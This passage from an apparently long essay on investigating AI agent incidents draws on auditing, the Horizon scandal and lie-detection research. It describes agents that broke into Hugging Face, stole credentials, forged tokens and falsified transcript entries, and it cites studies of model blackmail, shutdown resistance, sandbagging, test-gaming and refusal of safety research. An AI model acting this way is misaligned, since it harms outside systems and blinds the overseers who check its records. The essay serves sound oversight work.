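Repeated purposeful steps are one sign that an apparent accident may have been deliberate. A faulty program may repeat the same failed command thousands of times, but an agent that switches methods when blocked and keeps working toward the same result is probably pursuing that result, not failing at random. Such persistence doesn't show that the agent had its own aims, because developers train agents to persist with assigned tasks. The attack on Hugging Face took many steps, but most of the agents were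 trying to pass their test. Investigators could replay such a run with a task that the agent can solve honestly. If the agent then leaves other companies' servers alone, the assigned task is probably enough to explain the attack.

Breaking a limit is more serious if the agent knew about it, so investigators first have to establish that it did. They can check whether the instruction was in the model's context when it acted, and whether another instruction contradicted it. If the agent wrote that its next step was forbidden and then took it, that is good evidence of misalignment rather than a mistake. It doesn't establish the agent's motive or what the agent believed about its situation. Claude Mythos 5, for example, wrote during its upload that its environment was simulated. An agent that believes this may know the rule but think it doesn't apply.

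Altered or missing records should change the inquiry immediately, because every later conclusion may depend on them. But as with SilkAir's recorders, a gap alone does not show why the records are missing. An agent might delete logs because the disk is full. Investigators can test this by checking which entries are missing, since a clean-up would normally remove the oldest or largest files, whereas concealment would remove the incriminating ones. Even proof of falsification does not establish whom the agent wanted to deceive. In the OpenAI incident, the target was apparently the automated scorer, not people.

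Earlier trial runs can show that an act was not a one-off slip. Investigators should search an agent's previous actions for smaller versions of the harmful one, as BEA did with the morning flight. The Germanwings co-pilot remembered the first flight during the second, but separate runs of a model usually share no memory, so a similar attempt by another copy last month may reflect a common disposition or a habit from training rather than a plan. It could be a rehearsal if the agents had a way to pass on what they learned, such as the message board in the OpenAI incident. Small trials are also good engineering practice, so it matters whether the agent concealed the trial or reported it.

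Minor breaches are so common in training that developers could not open a full inquiry into each one. One workable rule is to open one whenever records have been altered, and to open one for the other three signs only when two of them occur together or the agent has affected a real system outside its test. This rule would miss some cases, and developers would have to adjust it as they learned how often it was wrong.

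When a trigger is met, investigators should open a second line of inquiry and continue the first. Engineers still need to find the faulty permission or the impossible task that gave the agent its opportunity. Other staff should copy the records to a place the agent can't reach and keep the findings out of systems it can read. Investigators should keep checking for triggers until the inquiry ends, because early explanations can be wrong. Anthropic, for example, has changed its account of its own incidents.

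Such a rule could have helped OpenAI on 27 June, when responders saw no need to stop the test in which agents were using a message board. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and were repeatedly working around that limit. Under the rule, those two findings together would have been enough reason to protect the records and alert someone with the authority to stop the tests, 11 days before the agents began gathering on the rebuilt service.

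## Checking records against an outside source

Investigators who suspect that an agent has altered its records need something to compare those records with. Auditors face the same problem with company accounts. They use independent confirmation, which means checking a record with an outside party through a channel the suspect does not control. If a company's books show €10 million at a bank, the auditor asks the bank directly to confirm the balance.

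### How auditors confirm a balance

International Standard on Auditing 505 (ISA 505) sets out how most of the world's auditors do this. The American equivalent is PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. ISA 505 largely leaves it to auditors to judge when to confirm a balance. PCAOB is stricter about cash held by others, where auditors must either confirm the balance or look directly at the outside party's own records. The procedure is much the same under both:

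1. The auditor picks the balances to confirm. A dishonest manager would pick the real ones.
2. The auditor checks that the request is properly addressed. In practice this means finding the bank's address somewhere other than in the company's files.
3. The auditor sends the request and receives the reply directly, because anyone in between could change either. If the bank replies to the company by mistake, the auditor asks it to reply again.
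4. The auditor looks for signs of interception, such as an unfamiliar return address, a missing signature or no copy of the original request.
5. If nobody replies, the auditor follows up. If that fails too, the auditor needs other evidence, such as a look at the account on the bank's own secure website. A spoken answer counts as no reply.

A failure at the second step allowed one fraud to continue for years. Russell Wasendorf, who ran the Iowa futures broker Peregrine Financial Group, rented a post office box and passed it off as his bank's address. Requests for confirmation came to him, and he forged the replies. According to the confession quoted in the FBI's 2012 criminal complaint, he had been stealing from customers for nearly 20 years. More than $200 million was missing. The scheme collapsed when the industry's regulator began confirming balances with banks electronically.

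The wording of the request also affects the quality of the evidence. An auditor can state the balance and ask whether it is right, or leave a blank for the bank to fill in. Blank forms may give better evidence, since nobody can just tick "agree", but fewer people return them. The weakest version asks for a reply only if the figure is wrong, so silence counts as agreement. The PCAOB does not accept this as sufficient evidence by itself.

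Auditors must also consider whether the outside party has reasons to mislead them, and whether the company could interfere with any service that carries the messages. The PCAOB forbids auditors from using a service whose controls the company can override.

### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard, a German payments company, reported large profits from business that partner firms handled for it in Asia and the Middle East. A trustee supposedly held Wirecard's share of the money in accounts, first in Singapore and later at two banks in the Philippines. By 2020 the accounts were said to hold €1.9 billion, about a quarter of Wirecard's total assets.

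The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that EY, Wirecard's auditor, had not asked the Singapore bank directly about the money when it audited the accounts for 2016 to 2018. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. The trustee was technically an outside party, but it worked for Wirecard, so its statements could not replace confirmation from the bank.

Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG, another accounting firm, to investigate press allegations of fraud. In its special audit of April 2020, KPMG could not verify about €1 billion in the trust accounts because it lacked adequate bank evidence. It also could not establish whether the partner business had produced the reported revenue. The trustee had stopped working for Wirecard and did not cooperate. KPMG's finding was careful, but it would have been a serious mistake to conclude from it that Wirecard's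 accounts were sound, because a balance that nobody can confirm after months of asking is a warning sign.

In June 2020 both Philippine banks disowned the documents that supposedly proved the balances. The country's central bank said the money had never entered the Philippine financial system. Wirecard conceded that the €1.9 billion probably did not exist and filed for insolvency on 25 June.

EY said that people in several countries had conspired to supply false confirmations, and that even a thorough audit may miss such an elaborate fraud. That is a reasonable explanation for the forged Philippine papers, but it does not explain why, for three years' accounts, nobody checked with the bank in Singapore. In 2023 the German audit regulator, APAS, found that EY had breached its professional duties in those audits. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits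 of companies of public interest, such as listed companies and banks.

### Madoff's invented trades

Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money, while his clients thought he was buying shares and options for them. His staff looked up past prices, chose trades that would have produced the returns he wanted, and printed statements to match. When the scheme collapsed in December 2008, those statements showed balances totaling about $65 billion.

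The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had been warned repeatedly. Its inspector general, in *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009), counted six substantive complaints since 1992, followed by three examinations and two investigations. None of them included a proper check of the trades with an independent third party. The SEC came close several times:

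- In 2004 examiners drafted a letter asking the brokers' self-regulatory body for Madoff's trading data. They never sent it, because going through the data would have taken too long.
- In 2005 examiners wrote to a financial institution that Madoff had named as handling his trades. It replied that it had no relevant activity for the period, and they did not pursue this.
- In 2006 Madoff testified that his trades went through the Depository Trust Company, which keeps the central record of who holds American shares, and gave his account number. He assumed that someone would call the company on Monday and that he was finished. Nobody checked.

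After Madoff confessed, SEC staff needed only a few days and a call to the depository to establish that he had not made the trades.

Examiners missed the fraud partly because they suspected Madoff of a different offence, front-running, which means trading for yourself just ahead of your clients' orders. Front-running involves real trades, so examiners had less reason to ask whether the trades had happened. They spent their time on the records he gave them, and when they caught him in contradictions, they let him explain.

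### Could the returns have been real?

Harry Markopolos, a Boston options specialist, was asked by his employer to design a product that could match Madoff's returns. He never saw Madoff's books, but he concluded that nobody could match those returns honestly. He first wrote to the SEC in 2000, and in 2005 he sent it a memorandum titled *The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud*.

Madoff claimed to hold a basket of shares in large American companies and to limit his losses with options on the S&P 100 index. Such a strategy should lose money fairly often when the market falls, but one fund that invested with Madoff reported only seven losing months in 14 and a half years.

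There were also too few options. Each contract covered 100 times the index, which stood at about 570 in late 2005, so it protected roughly $57,000 of shares. Markopolos estimated that Madoff's funds held between $20 billion and $50 billion. To protect even $20 billion, Madoff would have needed about 350,000 contracts at once, more than Markopolos believed the market could supply.

This kind of test needs only public data, and the suspect cannot interfere with it. It shows that a story is false, but not what really happened. Markopolos offered the SEC two explanations, front-running and a Ponzi scheme, though he thought a Ponzi scheme was far more likely. Somebody still had to call the depository to find out which was right.

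### How many records to check

Nobody can confirm every record, so auditors often check a sample. If a share *p* of the records is false, one random check finds a genuine record with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* checks find only genuine ones with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

To be 95% sure of catching one, *n* must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

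| Share of records that are false | Checks needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 7% | 42 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed depends on how rare the false records are. The total number of records hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it, in which case slightly fewer checks are enough.

The formula assumes that the records are chosen at random. If the suspect supplies the sample, it may contain no false records, however large it is. Sampling at random can also be wrong when a few items matter far more than the rest. Wirecard's trust accounts were a handful of entries worth a quarter of the company. An auditor should confirm all such items and sample only the smaller ones.

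The formula also assumes that a check always exposes a false record. If it does so with probability *d*, then *p* becomes *d* × *p*. If 7% of the records are false and a check exposes a false one half the time, investigators need 85 checks instead of 42. If the suspect can also forge the outside reply, *d* is zero and no number of checks will expose a false record.

Investigators checking AI transcripts also have to decide what counts as one record. The 7% figure in the OpenAI incident was a share of transcripts, so 42 checks would be enough only if each covered a whole transcript. Checking only one tool call from each of 42 transcripts would very probably miss everything.

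### Who else keeps a record of an agent's actions

An agent's transcript corresponds to the company's ledger. Other organisations and systems often hold a counterpart:

| Outside evidence | What it can confirm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of a company whose servers the agent reached | Which requests arrived and what they changed | What the agent did elsewhere, and where a relayed request came from |
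| Network records | Which machines connected, when, and how much data moved | The content, which is usually encrypted |
| Usage and billing records | How long a machine ran and how much text the model produced | What the agent did with the time |
| A rerun of the agent's work | Whether a claimed result holds up | How the agent first obtained it |

Billing records are a good test of whether a transcript is complete. Suppose the company that runs the model charges for 2.6 million tokens of output, but the transcript has only 2 million. Investigators need to account for the other 600,000, though failed requests and retries may explain some of them. The comparison should cover only text the model wrote, because the model rereads its earlier text at each step and the provider may charge for it every time. In the OpenAI case, an agent's program posted a message hours after the agent's transcript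 ended. Usage records might have settled whether the agent itself was still running.

Investigators can look for each action in the transcript in an outside record, which exposes actions the agent invented. To find actions it left out, they can start from the outside record and look for matching entries in the transcript, as Wijk and colleagues did when they traced messages on the board back to transcripts. This second check deserves more effort because an agent hiding an attack is more likely to omit actions than to invent them.

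METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and some of those agents fabricated results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The simplest way for an investigator to check a result that an agent reports is to rerun the agent's code with the same data on a clean machine and see whether the same number comes out. A different number does not prove that the agent made up the original, because many programs involve chance and live websites change, so it is worth running the work several times.

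One of the falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues found would have been easy to catch this way. The transcript contained a command to print the word "REAL" and then pause, but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST", and it came back at once. A rerun would have exposed the wrong word, but the missing pause was enough to show that the entry was false, much as Markopolos detected Madoff's fraud through arithmetic. An investigator could likewise catch an agent that reports ten hours of computation after a run of 20 minutes.

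### Hugging Face's record of the break-in

Hugging Face published its first account of the attack, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack. The disclosure describes an autonomous system that entered through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face did not yet know which model was responsible, so it could not have fitted its account to OpenAI's, which makes the disclosure valuable as confirmation.

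On 27 July Hugging Face published a much more detailed timeline. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to this timeline, which makes it less independent than the earlier account.

The two companies' evidence matched on three details. One was the credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's internal Artifactory server and the outside account that the agents used for storage. The credentials alone would only have suggested a link, since more than one attacker can hold the same stolen password, but an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to leave traces of OpenAI's server.

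The timing also matches. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), by the Italian technology company noze, counts the actions on each day. By far the most were on 11 July, with 7,677, or 44% of the total. Using times they had estimated from OpenAI's data, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' messages peaked on the same day. But they relied on the two companies' timelines for some technical details of the attack, so agreement on those details is not independent confirmation.

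Outside records are much better at showing what happened than who did it or why. Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent", but OpenAI's transcripts show about 700 agents. Hugging Face inferred that the aim was to steal test solutions, but it could not read the agents' reasoning. That reasoning more often indicated that the target was the scorer.

Even the list of actions took work to extract. The agents had split up, compressed and encrypted much of what they sent. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that analysts recovered after reproducing the encryption. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, adds that agents' monologues and test code resembling malicious software were mixed in with the real events.

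Investigators can test whether OpenAI's transcripts are nearly complete without matching all 17,600 actions to them. If they picked 300 of the actions at random and found every one in the transcripts, that would be good evidence that the transcripts are nearly complete.

### When the suspect can write to both records

Most of Hugging Face's list of actions came from the agents' logs on a sandbox at a third company, which the agents had broken into and used as a base. They had root access there, so they could have edited or deleted those logs before Hugging Face recovered them. The list became stronger evidence when Hugging Face matched actions with its own platform's logs, because an action recorded in both places is hard to dispute. Actions found only in the sandbox logs still rest on a record the agents controlled. If the agents deleted an action from that record, it might show up only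 in Hugging Face's logs, if at all.

The agents could have reached some of those platform logs too, because they had administrator access to parts of Hugging Face's systems. They had also obtained the key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens, so they could issue valid tokens of their own. Even an accurate log could therefore list the wrong user, as Duronio's lawyer argued about the logs at UBS.

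Relays cause a similar problem. OpenAI described a case in which an agent built a web address containing its own code and had a public screenshot service open it. The code ran in the service's browser and fetched data from Hugging Face, which the agent then read from the screenshot. Hugging Face's logs would show a visit from the screenshot service, so an investigator also needs that service's logs to trace the request to its source.

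The closest parallel to Wasendorf's post office box was in OpenAI's own systems. From 9 July, agents stored their own version of a software image (a packaged copy of a program and everything it needs) in Artifactory under the name of a trusted one. Any machine that requested the trusted image could have received the agents' version. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. But an investigator who rebuilt a test from Artifactory to rerun an agent's work might have run the agents' version without knowing it.

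Agreement between two records counts as confirmation only if no single suspect could have written both. According to US prosecutors, Bernard Madoff's staff produced fake depository reports to show to people who asked for proof. An examiner who compared those reports with Madoff's client statements would have found that they matched, because both came from the same office.

PCAOB's rule about messaging services suggests a practical test. Before relying on an outside source, investigators can list every password, key and account the agent held, with the dates, and work out which records each one let it change. For the period concerned, those records are no better as evidence than the agent's own statements. Other records can still serve as confirmation, which may be a reason to look for routine ones. noze reports that Hugging Face used records of network traffic volume to rule out bulk copying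 of an internal database. It also compared its published software with the hashes it expected and found that they matched. The reliability of both checks depends on where Hugging Face kept the traffic records and the expected hashes, since the agents had also collected credentials for its cloud accounts and code repositories. The agents could not have changed a copy of the hashes held by another organisation since before 9 July, unless they had broken in there too.

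## Ruling out faults and innocent explanations before accusing

Records can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with them. An investigator who finds money missing from an account, or a forbidden command in a transcript, may be looking at a fault in the software that made the record. Investigators at the British Post Office ignored this possibility for years, and courts convicted hundreds of innocent people as a result.

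### The Horizon prosecutions

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, in branches across the country. Sub-postmasters, who ran most branches as self-employed contractors, entered each sale and payment, and Horizon calculated how much cash the branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office called the difference a shortfall and expected the sub-postmaster to repay it.

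Post Office investigators generally presumed that a shortfall meant theft or carelessness. The Post Office could also prosecute people itself, without first convincing the police or the public prosecutor. Its own investigator reported finding no evidence that Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, had stolen anything. The Post Office still charged her with stealing about £36,000, and dropped that charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting.

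Many sub-postmasters admitted false accounting because the system had left them little choice. They had to confirm their accounts at the end of each period to keep trading, and Horizon gave them no way to mark a figure as disputed. Those who could not pay the shortfall often signed for cash they did not have. This looked like a cover-up to an investigator who already suspected theft.

The rise in convictions after the Post Office introduced Horizon should have been a warning. In the seven years before Horizon, courts convicted an average of six sub-postmasters or their staff a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage*. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, puts the total for 1999 to 2015 at more than 900, or over 50 a year. If the new system had been catching thieves whom the old paper accounts had missed, investigators should usually have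 been able to find out where the money went, but in case after case they could not.

A rough calculation shows how misleading a shortfall could be. Suppose 12 of 12,000 sub-postmasters steal in a given year, twice the old number of convictions, and a software fault creates a false shortfall at one branch in 200. Investigators would then find 12 shortfalls caused by theft and 60 caused by the fault, so five out of six suspects would be innocent.

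### One fault, step by step

In October 2015 a sub-postmistress from Dalmellington in Scotland was moving cash to an outreach branch, a part-time counter that serves a smaller community. The fault she ran into is one of many that Mr Justice Fraser examined in the High Court's Horizon Issues judgment of December 2019:

1. She scanned the barcode on a pouch containing £8,000, and Horizon recorded the cash as received.
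2. The screen should have moved on, but it stayed where it was, so she pressed Enter again.
3. Each press recorded another £8,000. By the time she stopped, Horizon had recorded four pouches, or £32,000.
4. The branch had only received £8,000, so it now appeared to be £24,000 short.

Fujitsu searched its records and found 112 such duplicates at 88 branches over about five years. Staff had corrected 108 of them at the time. They could do this because the sending branch's record of each transfer showed a single pouch. They had been correcting duplicates since 2010 without tracing the cause.

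That fault came too late to explain most of the prosecutions. But Fraser found many others, and judged the version of Horizon in use until 2010 "not remotely robust". He was ruling in a civil case that about 550 sub-postmasters had brought against the Post Office. He found that Horizon's errors could and did cause the kind of shortfalls that the Post Office had blamed on sub-postmasters.

### Remote access and isolated complaints

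Prosecutors also relied on the idea that only the people in a branch could change its accounts. As late as 2015 the Post Office publicly denied that anyone could edit a branch's transactions remotely. Fraser found that Fujitsu staff had been able to insert, change and delete data in the older version of Horizon without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. Some inserted entries would have looked as if they came from the branch.

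The Post Office had reason to know this. In 2010 some of its staff met Fujitsu staff to discuss a fault that had affected about 60 branches. One of the fixes listed in the meeting notes was for Fujitsu to write a new value into a branch's accounts. According to the notes, this could prompt questions about tampering, and news of the fault could affect court cases in which branches were disputing Horizon's figures. That October a jury convicted Seema Misra, a sub-postmistress in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000. The Post Office had not told her lawyers about the fault.

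Remote access by Fujitsu's staff matters even without proof that they framed anyone. Once somebody else can write to an account, investigators can no longer safely conclude that the accused user made an entry, and they need further evidence of who made each one.

Sub-postmasters did complain about Horizon. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the helpline 91 times about his shortfalls before the Post Office sued him, and the legal costs bankrupted him. Many callers later testified that helpline staff had told them nobody else was having trouble. Each court then examined one branch's accounts, and a defendant who blamed the computer seemed to be making excuses. Société Générale's staff had missed Kerviel's wrongdoing because they closed his alerts one at a time. The Post Office also handled complaints about Horizon one at a time, and so missed the evidence that its suspects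 were innocent.

The Post Office nearly collected this evidence in 2013, when it began weekly calls for staff to report problems with Horizon so that prosecutors could tell defendants about them. That August, Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, wrote that he had been told of an instruction to shred the minutes of the calls. He warned that destroying them could amount to perverting the course of justice.

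### What the convictions cost

A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It found that courts had wrongly convicted around 1,000 people, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. At least 59 people contemplated suicide, and there is a "real possibility" that 13 killed themselves because of what had happened to them. Others were never convicted but lost their homes, businesses and reputations because they used their own money to cover shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office said in its response to the volume, *We apologise unreservedly*, that it had paid over £1.2 billion in redress to 9,100 people.

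The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report covers only the human impact and redress. The inquiry is also examining how the Post Office gathered evidence for its prosecutions, and what senior people there and at Fujitsu knew and when (*Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read*, 2025). Its findings on these questions have been delayed repeatedly. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gives September 2026 as the earliest possible date, and an unlikely one. The police are waiting for the final report before they recommend any charges.

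In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Hamilton's and Misra's, and found that the Post Office had failed in its duties to investigate and disclose evidence. Dealing with the remaining cases one by one would have taken years, so Parliament quashed most of them together in the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which became law on 24 May 2024. Ministers accepted that this might clear some people who had stolen. The failure to investigate properly probably helped some thieves too, because bad evidence had made it impossible to separate the guilty from the innocent quickly.

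Some older cases remain open. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture, which ran from floppy disks on separate computers and also had faults. The Labour peer Lord Beamish told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal, although the government had agreed to compensate the program's users. One sub-postmistress had died, and her elderly husband was continuing her case.

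### The presumption that computers work

English law made these convictions easier to obtain. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone relying on computer evidence to show three things, as Baroness Chakrabarti explains in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026):

- Nobody had used the computer improperly.
- The computer was working properly at all relevant times.
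- Any faults had not affected its output.

In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, consulted on dropping the requirement. The Post Office supported the change, calling the rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". Its lawyer argued that the defence could still challenge the evidence. Parliament repealed section 69 in a 1999 Act, and the repeal took effect in 2000, while the Post Office was installing Horizon in its branches. Courts went back to an older presumption that a computer was operating correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary, as summarised in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

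As Green (2023) explains in *Computer says guilty*, the repeal moved the burden of proof on this point from the prosecutor to the defendant. A defendant could in theory rebut the presumption, but the evidence of faults was in the records of Fujitsu and the Post Office, and a defendant needed some evidence of a fault to justify asking for those records. Sub-postmasters also lacked the technical and accounting skills to find a fault, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*. The Post Office's lawyer had been right that the defence was free to argue, but without access to the system the defence had little evidence to support its case.

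Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice's call for evidence closed in April 2025. In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69, then withdrew the amendment. In March she returned with a redrafted version, and her ally Lord Arbuthnot told the Lords he had the impression that the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases.

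The *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of making prosecutors prove in every case that a computer worked correctly. The worry is reasonable, since many trials involve phone records, messages or camera footage. The committee approved narrower amendments, which ministers were to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. The amendments did not appear in the next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on 29 June. None of these steps abolishes the presumption.

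An AI developer could easily make the same presumption about its own logs and tools. Proving that every one of them works before investigating would be impractical, but the developer can identify the few records an accusation depends on and test those. In the Horizon case, testing whether the software duplicated transactions would have been more useful than printing the shortfall again.

### Alarming AI behaviour with less alarming causes

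Misleading evidence in AI cases usually comes from the situation the model was put in. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which researchers found a more benign explanation for worrying behaviour. They include the blackmail experiments, where removing one instruction cut the blackmail rate from 86% to 18%, and the shutdown tests, where clearer instructions ended the behaviour.

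In another case, researchers told Google's Gemini 3 Pro to use only one specified tool, but the tool had been corrupted, and the model got round the restriction. This looked like deliberate deception. When Singh added instructions on what to do if the tool did not work, the behaviour disappeared. Without those instructions, the model had to choose between disobeying and giving up.

The AI model DeepSeek R1 seemed to underperform on purpose in a mathematics test after seeing documents that described what would happen to its deployment if it scored too well. Its reasoning showed that it often took the documents as an instruction to do badly, although an investigator might suspect that it was hiding its ability in order to protect itself. One possible cause is reinforcement learning, in which an odd detail in the environment usually matters to the task. A model trained this way may treat any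 surprising document as a hint about what it should do.

In a third test, Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would make an older model better at mathematics in general. It often copied answers from its practice problems into the prompt, which raises the practice score but teaches the older model nothing. It stopped when the software made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The essay attributes the copying to poor judgement rather than an intention to cheat. That may be right, but a model that was cheating deliberately might also have stopped, because the question showed that somebody cared about the answer.

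Ten cases picked to make a point do not show how often alarming behaviour is innocent. The explanations also differ in how much they excuse. DeepSeek R1 seems to have misunderstood what people wanted, which would make its poor scores a mistake. Lindner and colleagues found that some Gemini models recognised a test for a particular kind of misconduct and then chose to commit it. This is less frightening than a secret plan, but it is still deliberate. Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated its surroundings as a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. That belief is harmless only if it is true, and Claude Mythos 5 wrote much the same thing while uploading malicious software to a real public repository.

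### When the innocent explanation is wrong

Investigators can also be too quick to clear a suspect. Société Générale's control staff accepted Kerviel's lies, and Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks. AI developers are particularly prone to this error because they have an interest in believing that their models are safe. Blaming a confusing prompt or a broken tool may suit them, just as blaming sub-postmasters suited the Post Office, which had an interest in believing that Horizon worked. The Horizon case is therefore a better argument for testing most strictly whichever explanation protects the organisation's own product than for always leaning towards innocence.

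A capable model with aims of its own could also exploit real faults. If a tool often fails, the model could do harm during a failure and leave investigators to blame the tool. Finding an innocent explanation would then be weak evidence of innocence, since investigators would expect to find one either way. They have to test whether the explanation is true, for example by repairing the tool and seeing what the model does next.

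*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a case in which a model was cleared, though the researchers themselves doubt that finding. Kimi K2 Thinking had a coding task that it could finish properly only by fixing many old errors. In 13% of runs it used a workaround that broke its instructions, often after remarking how much work the fixes would be. To test whether it would hide this, the researchers let it choose how widely a reviewer should look at its work. A narrow review would miss the workaround, so they expected a model that was covering up to choose it more often when it had cheated than when it had not. Kimi never chose the narrow review.

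The authors found real laziness but no substantial evidence of misalignment, and added that they "could easily be wrong". The model might have recognised the test or failed to understand it. Misalignment also depends on what the model knew when it acted, not on whether it hid the act afterwards, since a model could knowingly skip work and be open about it. The review test is better evidence about concealment than about knowledge.

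In another case where the innocent explanation is doubtful, the UK AI Security Institute found in tests that Claude 4.5 models were refusing to help with some kinds of safety research, such as work on reducing self-preservation in AI. Anthropic looked into similar cases with a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and found that it may have mistaken the requests for a jailbreak, an attempt to trick a model into breaking its rules. This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic studied a different model and concluded only that the explanation may be right. An investigator should record such a case as unresolved.

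### What to check before alleging misalignment

Suspicion is enough reason to protect the evidence, but an accusation needs more, and the following five checks should come first.

| Check | What to do | What would point back to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | Run the same commands without the model and compare the results. Look for lost error messages and impossible tasks | The tools worked, or the agent noticed the fault and exploited it |
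| Conflicting instructions | Read everything the model had in front of it, then rerun the task after stating which instruction comes first | It does the same thing once the conflict has gone |
| Outside attackers | Search the pages, files and messages it read for hidden instructions, and check who else held its passwords and keys | Nothing it read, and no outside login, explains the act |
| Logging errors | Look for repeated, missing or misdated entries, and compare them with a record the agent could not change | The independent record shows the same act |
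| Similar reports elsewhere | Search earlier incidents, other users' complaints and the tool's known faults | Other models behave well with the same tools, and this one misbehaves with different ones |

The logging check covers errors that look like misconduct. If a connection drops, the software around a model may resend the same command. The log could then show four deletions when the model had issued only one, much as Horizon recorded four pouches at Dalmellington. Investigators can compare the commands in the model's output with those the receiving system carried out.

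Similar reports are harder to interpret with AI than they were with Horizon. Hundreds of sub-postmasters who did not know each other were unlikely to have all started stealing when the same software arrived, so their complaints suggested a fault in the software. A thousand copies of one model may share a disposition as well as a tool, so either could explain a thousand similar reports. Investigators can test each separately by giving the same tools to a different model, and then giving the suspect model different tools. If both changes stop the behaviour, the cause is probably some combination of the two, and fixing either may be enough for now.

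For each possible explanation, investigators should record whether they tested and excluded it, tested it and could not tell, or did not test it. Only the first counts as ruling it out. In the Horizon cases, prosecutors often assumed a fault did not exist when nobody had looked for it. It would also help to give one person full access to the records and have them argue for the innocent explanation, since an AI agent cannot instruct a lawyer. Baroness Kidron asked the Lords in March 2026 how a defendant could make a case without proper access to the system that had produced the evidence, a question to which sub-postmasters never had a good answer.

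Finding a fault does not always clear the agent. The impossible ExploitGym tasks were OpenAI's error. They explain why the agents started looking for other routes, but not why they went on to attack Hugging Face. Investigators need to run the checks separately for each important act, because an agent may at first respond honestly to a broken tool and later knowingly break a rule.

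## Questioning the suspect

After checking for faults and comparing the records with outside sources, investigators can ask the suspect what happened. Fraud examiners usually leave this interview until last, and research on lie detection supports this practice. People are bad at telling whether someone is lying, but they do better when they have evidence the suspect doesn't know about.

### How well people spot lies

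*Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents, covering 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths without training or equipment. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, which suggests that people tend to believe what they hear.

Experience doesn't seem to help investigators much in detecting lies. *Interrogating to detect deception and truth* (Hartwig, 2005) tested 30 criminal investigators who had spent an average of almost 22 years in the police. Each interviewed a student who might have taken part in a mock drug deal, then watched a colleague's interview on video. They were right 56.7% of the time in both tasks, which is too close to chance to show skill in such a small group.

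One reason is that people look for the wrong signs. They commonly expect liars to avoid eye contact, shift about and touch their faces, according to *I Told You So!*, a paper on such beliefs. In *Cues to deception* (2003), DePaulo and colleagues examined 158 possible signs of lying. Nearly three quarters had no link with lying, and most of the others had only a weak one.

Even those weak links may be exaggerated. In *Lessons From Pinocchio*, Luke used computer simulations to show how small studies and a preference for publishing positive results could have inflated them. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* adds that, assuming only a slight preference of this kind, the published evidence is what we would expect if nobody could spot a lie from speech or behaviour. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* (2020) concludes that decades of work have not found one reliable non-verbal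 sign of lying.

Nervousness is an especially poor guide to guilt, because an innocent person accused of a serious crime has good reason to be nervous too. *Unraveling the Misconception About Deception and Nervous Behavior* describes an experiment in which smugglers looked calmer than non-smugglers. Observers who reported watching for nerves were right only 39.2% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

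### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions, and an examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. The US government asked for a scientific review of the use of polygraphs on staff. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), found that the test works well above chance, though well below perfection, when the questions concern a specific event and the person has not been trained to beat it.

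Screening employees is harder. "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a clear answer, but people may not know whether they have ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. Spies are also very rare. To show the effect, the National Research Council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test more accurate than the evidence supports:
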